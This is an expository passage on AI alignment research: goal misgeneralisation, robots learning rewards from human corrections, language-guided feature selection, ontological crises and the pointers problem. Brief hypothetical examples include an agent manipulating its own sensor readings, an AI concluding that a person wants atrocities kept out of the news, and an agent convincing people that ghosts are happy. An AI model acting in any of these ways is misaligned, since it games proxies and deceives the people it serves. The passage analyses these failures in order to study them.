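Shah and colleagues reply that, under their definition, an agent has a goal if its behaviour fits that goal. The agent doesn't have to want anything or represent the goal internally. Describing the agent as having a goal is useful if the description predicts its behaviour in new situations better than a list of responses to cues would.

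By that standard, another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is stronger evidence than CoinRun. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner, in mazes it had not seen. Always moving up or right would often lead to a dead end, so the mouse needed more than a preferred direction.

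Brown and Young's results are harder to classify. Their scores predict the agents' choices well, but an agent "drawn to crosses" could be pursuing crosses as a goal or using them as a cue. The same difficulty arises in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), where the agent reliably fetched a key when it needed to unlock a door, but a key also influenced its path when there was no door to open.

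*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stronger notion, an internally represented goal, which may be a learned reward model or another representation with a similar role. Behaviour alone can't establish that an agent has one, but it can show how the agent responds to an obstacle. An agent with a goal, in either sense, will look for a way around it, while an agent that only follows a cue will stop.

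## What if people and the agent describe the world differently?

The robot that followed the lamp had a correct reward from its designer. Many robots instead have to infer the reward from what people do, which can fail when a person acts on something the robot doesn't represent.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, straight over an open laptop. The laptop's owner takes hold of the arm and steers it around the laptop. The robot describes its path by one feature, the cup's height above the table. Its reward is a weight w times the sum of the heights at ten points along the path, and w starts at zero. The robot's own path stays at 30 cm, so the heights add up to 3 metres. The owner also happens to push the arm down, so five points on the corrected path are at 20 cm and the heights add up to 2.5 metres.

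A common rule changes each weight in proportion to how much the correction changed that feature:

new w = old w + α × (total on the corrected path − total on the robot's path)

With α = 1, w becomes −0.5, so the robot learns that lower is better. Next time it will carry the coffee over the laptop again, but lower. If the owner had kept the height steady, the totals would have been equal and the robot would have learned nothing.

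### When do two representations agree?

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that many failures in robot learning happen because people and robots represent the task differently. In their model, a person and a robot observe the same states s through different senses. The person turns observations o_H into a representation φ_H(o_H), which keeps what matters for the task, and judges outcomes by a reward r_H defined on that representation. The robot has its own observations o_R and representation φ_R(o_R), and it fits a reward on φ_R to the person's behaviour. This works only if φ_R can express the person's reasons; otherwise, the robot explains the behaviour with whatever features it has.

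They measure how well the two representations agree by

alignment = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × (number of dimensions in φ_R)

The first term measures how closely a linear map F can recover the person's features from the robot's. The map has to be linear so that the robot can learn it from few examples. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every dimension, because irrelevant features make the robot more likely to learn accidental correlations.

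The penalty can favor leaving out features that rarely matter. Suppose there are 1,000 states, and a laptop feature is 1 in the ten states where the cup is over the laptop and 0 in the rest. Leaving it out adds at most 10 to the error. If λ is 20, the robot that represents only height gets the better score, even though the owner would intervene in exactly those ten states. Nobody can observe φ_H directly, so the formula also describes an ideal that practical methods can only approximate.

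The paper reviews over 100 others and finds the same trade-off throughout. A representation with more of the right structure helps the robot learn what the person wants, but people have to do the work of building that structure.

### Teaching the missing feature

One way to avoid choosing features is to give the robot all the raw measurements and let a neural network find a reward that explains the person's demonstrations. But too many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) notes that after one demonstration of the detour, the robot might infer that the person likes upright cups or curved paths.

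Their method, which they introduced in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), has the person teach the missing feature separately. It runs as follows:

1. The person corrects the robot, which checks whether its existing features can explain the correction.
2. If they can't, the robot asks for feature traces. For a trace, the person puts the arm where the feature is strongest, here right above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.
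3. A small neural network learns the feature from the order of the states in each trace.
4. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, returns to the original correction and updates its reward.
5. It plans a new path.

The traces are economical because the person never has to put a number on anything. The feature should fall along each trace, so every pair of states gives a comparison. A trace of 31 states yields 465 of them. The network φ learns from these through the formula

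P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

which tolerates an occasional wobble of the hand. Extra comparisons tell the network that all traces start at about the same level and end at about the same level.

In the coffee example, let the laptop feature be 30 cm minus the cup's horizontal distance to the laptop's centre, or zero when the cup is farther than that. If five points on the robot's path are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 cm from the centre, the feature adds up to 0.9 metres, compared with zero on the corrected path. Bobu and colleagues update only the feature that changed most, because people find it easier to correct one thing at a time. The laptop feature changed by 0.9 and height by 0.5, so the robot learns to avoid the laptop and ignores the accidental dip.

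The check in the first step assumes that people choose paths with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward). Here β measures how well the robot's features explain the person's choices, and a low value means that the choices look nearly random. The robot asks for help when its estimate of β falls below a threshold, so it can overlook a missing feature if the features it already has explain the correction. If the owner had lifted the cup high over the laptop instead of going around it, "higher is better" would have explained the correction well, and the robot would not have asked.

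Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints and a raw state of 27 numbers. An expert taught it six features. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but passing between two objects needed more. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because the two were correlated in the data, so the researchers trained each network on only one of them.

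They then gave the robot two features and hid a third that the true reward depended on. In all three versions of this test, the robot learned a reward closer to the true one than a network trained on demonstrations did, however much data each received. Twelve volunteers with technical backgrounds also taught features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones, and still led to better rewards than the demonstrations did. However, the researchers told the volunteers which features to teach, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

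The advantage depends on good teaching. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method still did better most of the time, but the 2022 paper reports less clear results with features from novices. According to the 2024 review, well-taught features had a third of the error of raw measurements, while noisy ones did about as badly as raw measurements. In an outside comparison, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested its own method against two baselines, one of which was feature expansive reward learning with ten traces for each missing feature. A simulated person taught a real arm to reach a goal, and the paper's method did better than both baselines whenever a feature was missing.

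Some features are also hard to teach this way. A person who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know where the arm should start or which way to move it.

### Learning from judgements of similarity

People can often tell that two situations are alike without being able to say why. A robot can use these judgements to shape its whole representation at once. An experiment described in Bobu and colleagues' review compared embeddings trained with human supervision, embeddings trained without it, and raw measurements. The supervised embeddings usually matched the person's features best, but did poorly when trained on too little feedback. The unsupervised embeddings could be worse than the raw measurements.

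In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to video. A person ranks three clips. The robot treats the best clip as an anchor and adjusts its encoder so that the second clip lies closer to the anchor than the third. If their distances from the anchor are 1 and 3, the model gives this ranking a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), about 88 per cent, and training raises this probability. The distance between two clips is an optimal transport distance, the same idea as the Wasserstein distance used in bisimulation metrics. The robot then earns reward for making its own video resemble a preferred one.

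In a simple simulation, a robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone, or push two objects together instead of one at a time. Trained with 150 rankings, the robot avoided the zone as successfully as one trained on the true reward, and did better than the alternatives at pushing objects together. A network trained to predict reward directly from the same 150 rankings gave high rewards to some clips the person disliked, as did an encoder trained on 500 demonstrations to recognise progress through the task.

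A program that ranked clips by the true reward stood in for the person, so these results are little evidence of how reliably people would rank them. The rankings also reflect only which clips are better or worse for this task, so they don't require the encoder to separate two clips that are equally bad for different reasons. That difference could matter in the next task, as it did for encoders trained on a single reward.

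### Letting a language model choose what to keep

A language model has already read a great deal about coffee and laptops, which suggests a way to save people the teaching. In language-guided abstraction, which Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) present in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, the model selects the features. The method has three steps:

1. Software turns the camera image into a list of objects, with their colours and positions.
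2. The language model reads the task and decides, for each type of object and each colour, whether it matters.
3. The software blanks out everything else in the image.

The robot then learns to imitate demonstrations from the reduced images. Its policy never receives the instruction, so the selection has to provide all the task information the policy needs.

Peng and colleagues tested this in a simulated tabletop world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Tasks included picking up "something to drink water out of" and sweeping a block without touching a pan. The robot needed fewer demonstrations than one that imitated from full images. It did about as well as robots whose features 18 volunteers had selected by hand, which took much more time. The robot also handled new colours, extra objects and unfamiliar instructions better, such as "bring me a fruit"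 after training on tomatoes and apples.

In the simulator, the software had perfect labels for every object. On Spot, a walking robot with an arm, most failures came from the program that labeled objects. Similar errors affect the event detectors that reward machines use.

The language model may leave out something that matters. Suppose the instruction is "bring me the coffee", and the model keeps the cup and the person but drops the laptop. In half of the demonstrations, there is a laptop on the straight path and the person swerves 30 cm to avoid it. In the other half, there is no laptop and the person goes straight. With the laptop blanked out, the two kinds of scene look identical. Training minimises the squared difference from the person's movements, so the best the policy can do is swerve by the average, 15 cm, every time. More demonstrations would not stop it from swerving too little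 when there is a laptop and unnecessarily when there isn't.

Peng and colleagues offer two safeguards against omissions from the model's list. A person can edit the list before training, or the policy can receive the full image as well as the reduced one. Giving the policy both images still worked better than ordinary imitation when colours or objects changed, so a designer can keep the full image.

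### Finding preferences that nobody mentioned

When a person behaves differently in two scenes that look the same after abstraction, as in this example, the abstraction must have removed something that matters to them. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*. Their program searches for pairs of demonstrations that follow different paths although their reduced images match. It then prompts GPT-4 with descriptions of both original scenes and the fact that the person behaved differently. GPT-4 lists possible hidden preferences, such as "avoids electronics", with a probability for each, and then selects features again based on the most probable one.

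If the probabilities are too evenly spread, with an entropy above 1, the robot asks the person. For example, it would ask if it had four equally likely guesses, but not if it had two guesses at 90 and 10 per cent.

The researchers tried nine simulated scenarios, each with ten demonstrations in which the hidden preference made a difference and ten in which it didn't. The method tended to do better than language-guided abstraction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four scenarios. In a separate study, 12 people found it much less tiring to state a preference than to edit a list of features, and asking them led to better policies than letting GPT-4 guess. In another test, a person steered the robot Spot by remote control around a drill on the floor but over a shirt. The robot then acted on its own, avoiding a laptop, which hadn't appeared in any demonstration, and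 walking over a pair of trousers.

In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) look for missing features in the reward instead of the image. The robot fits a reward to the person's demonstrations using the features it has, then plans the best path under that reward. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, receives a description of the task and both the robot's and the person's paths. It names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot refits its reward with the new feature and repeats the process until its path is close enough to the person's.

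In the coffee example, the robot's path would run low over the laptop while the owner's went around it. That difference points fairly clearly to distance from the laptop, but it could also point to distance from the middle of the table. A single demonstration can't separate the two explanations, so the method relies on the language model to pick the one people usually care about.

The researchers scored the robot's paths from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. When the goal moved, the method scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 in three small grid worlds and 0.90 with a simulated arm that had to avoid a laptop. In these simulations, however, the program compared paths on the true features to determine when to stop, and a real robot would not have those features. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make that judgement instead.

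The three methods notice an omission in different circumstances:

| Method | What can reveal a missing laptop | When it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Language-guided abstraction | A person checks the list | Nobody checks it |
| Preference-conditioned version | Demonstrations differ in scenes that now look alike | The laptop is in the same place every time, or always absent |
| Contrastive explanations | The robot's planned path differs from the person's | The two paths already agree |

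All three would therefore miss a vase that stood well away from every demonstrated path, unless the language model included vases without being prompted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, so a current model might well omit less, but these experiments don't measure how often omissions occur.

### When the agent replaces its own model

All of these methods assume the robot can compute the missing feature from data it already records. The laptop's position, for example, is in that data, and the robot only has to learn that it matters. The problem is harder when the two descriptions don't contain the same things.

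The same mismatch can arise within a single agent when its model of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The new model predicts better, but the agent's utility function assigns numbers only to states of the old model, so it can't be applied to the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

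A designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility on the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it. The agent might also learn to manipulate the readings.

His alternative is to translate the utility. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model has a matrix Tˣ for every action x, which gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. A map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A second map goes the other way and is written φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. The utility of a new state is the expected utility of the old states it maps to.

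To choose the maps, the agent makes each model imitate the other as well as possible. It minimises

Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. The first term translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. This is an approximate form of bisimulation between two models. (The printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrix dimensions inconsistent. The version here follows the paper's text.)

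De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of a simple search was:

| New cell | Old cell it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
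| 3 | 2 or 3, each with probability of about one half |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end of the new corridor therefore has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, as most people would expect.

Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell of the old corridor, the same map would give the second new cell a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Suppose the designer chose the second cell because a charger stands there. Half credit for a cell without a charger makes no sense, but the map matches states by what they predict and doesn't take the designer's reasons into account. Translating the middle cell into the old model and back is also imperfect, returning the agent to the middle cell with a probability of only 28 per cent.

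De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is too slow for large models and requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same. More fundamentally, it can't distinguish two old states that lead to the same observations and respond to actions in the same way, even if one has a utility of 1 and the other 0. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states, so swapping these two states leaves the score unchanged.

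### Values about things that may not exist

A similar translation problem arises between a person and a machine that is trying to help. Wentworth (2020) begins *The Pointers Problem* by noting that people value things they infer but never directly observe, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, a person infers happiness from a smile, and cares about the happiness rather than the smile. People also care about strangers they will never meet, and want them to actually be happy, whatever anyone believes.

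A latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do. Wentworth's problem is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables a person's values refer to, if any do. He calls it the pointers problem because those variables feel to the person like pointers to real things.

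Asking people to judge outcomes does not solve this problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. Some of the worlds contain mass killings, but the person only notices them when a picture shows a news report about them. The AI may conclude that the person wants to keep mass killings out of the news. It has learned what raises the person's estimate of how good the world is, and that estimate can be wrong.

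The AI could instead describe its possible actions and let the person rank them. The person would then have to predict the consequences with limited time and an imperfect model of the world. Some actions may not fit that model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a medieval farmer's model.

Behaviour can also fail to reveal what a person values. Suppose a person's utility is the happiness of their neighbours plus k times the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices affect. The second term is the same for every available choice, so it has no effect on which one the person prefers. A person with k = 0 and one with k = 1 behave identically, and no method that learns only from choices can tell them apart. An AI with a wider reach than the person might be able to affect those strangers, and then k would matter a great deal.

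A helper that plans with the person's model therefore inherits the person's mistakes about how the world works, but if it plans with its own model, the things the person values may not correspond to anything in it. The theorems on omitted attributes assume that the missing attributes exist and that somebody could in principle list them. We can't assume this in the pointers problem.

### Whose beliefs should the agent use?

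Abram Demski, whose earlier writing gave the problem its name, replies that nobody should impose a translation from outside, because the person has preferences about how to translate. From the person's point of view, a good helper would use their beliefs as well as their values. Even an AI with a perfect copy of the person's utility function could make plans they had good reason to distrust if it became convinced that the moon was made of cheese. If the person would trust the AI's better model after seeing the evidence, an AI that started from the person's beliefs would come to trust it too, and could still use it.

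People's actual beliefs are full of errors, so Demski proposes using the beliefs and methods of reasoning that people would endorse on reflection. This also offers a way to handle ghosts. People often find out that something they valued isn't real, and they have views about better and worse ways to adjust, which an AI could try to learn. The approach seems right, but it requires the AI to learn something even less visible in behaviour than values are.

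A more formal approach builds the translation in from the start. The designer defines the utility on a loose model that leaves much of the world unspecified, and the agent considers only detailed models that come with a map back to the loose one, so the utility is already defined on every model it could adopt. De Blanc proposes something similar, translating the utility to all the agent's possible models before anyone switches the agent on. But the agent can then never adopt a model that lacks such a map, however well that model predicts.

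Describing a goal in words works well for things with common names. A capable AI will understand the word "laptop", and language-guided abstraction already uses words to pick out the right objects. But the AI's concept of a fusion power station might cover the most efficient way to produce fusion and leave out the safety features that a person takes for granted. Even understanding the word perfectly would not make the AI pursue what the person meant, because an agent's training determines what it pursues.

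### Do good predictors find the same abstractions?

The pointers problem would be much easier if people and machines tended to divide up the world in the same way. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that they do. Wentworth argues for it with the example of trees. The same pattern recurs across the Earth, and examining one tree reveals a lot about the others, so any agent that wants to predict well, even an alien, would gain by noticing it. De Blanc relies on a similar idea when he expects two good models of the same reality to resemble each other.

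The argument is strongest for objects that are common and leave plenty of evidence. It is weaker for the exact form of a representation. One model of a set of rectangles might store width and height, while another stores area and the ratio of the sides. Both contain the same information and predict equally well. But a person who cares about area can read it directly from the second model and has to multiply to get it from the first. Bobu and colleagues' linear measure would therefore count the first as misaligned.

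Robot experiments give mixed evidence. The 2024 review reports that embeddings trained without human supervision often fail to match human concepts, and that the matches that do occur are mainly due to accidental correlations. But those networks mostly learned from narrow data, so they are a poor test of a claim about good predictors. GPT-4 chose much the same features as people, but it had learned from text that people wrote, so the agreement doesn't show that an independent learner would choose the same features.

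Tian and colleagues' results fit a more modest version of the hypothesis. Their encoder had learned from ordinary photographs and at first responded mostly to the robot's arm. After they retrained it on 150 rankings, it responded to the objects and the goal. They retrained only the last layer, so the earlier layers must already have held the information about the objects. If that is typical, a general-purpose network may already contain most of the features people care about, but still need human feedback to identify which ones matter.

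Ghosts remain a hard case even for the full hypothesis. An agent that predicts people well has to represent what they believe about ghosts, perhaps very accurately, but that variable describes people's beliefs rather than ghosts. If people wanted ghosts to be happy, an agent that took this variable as its objective would try to convince people that the ghosts were happy.
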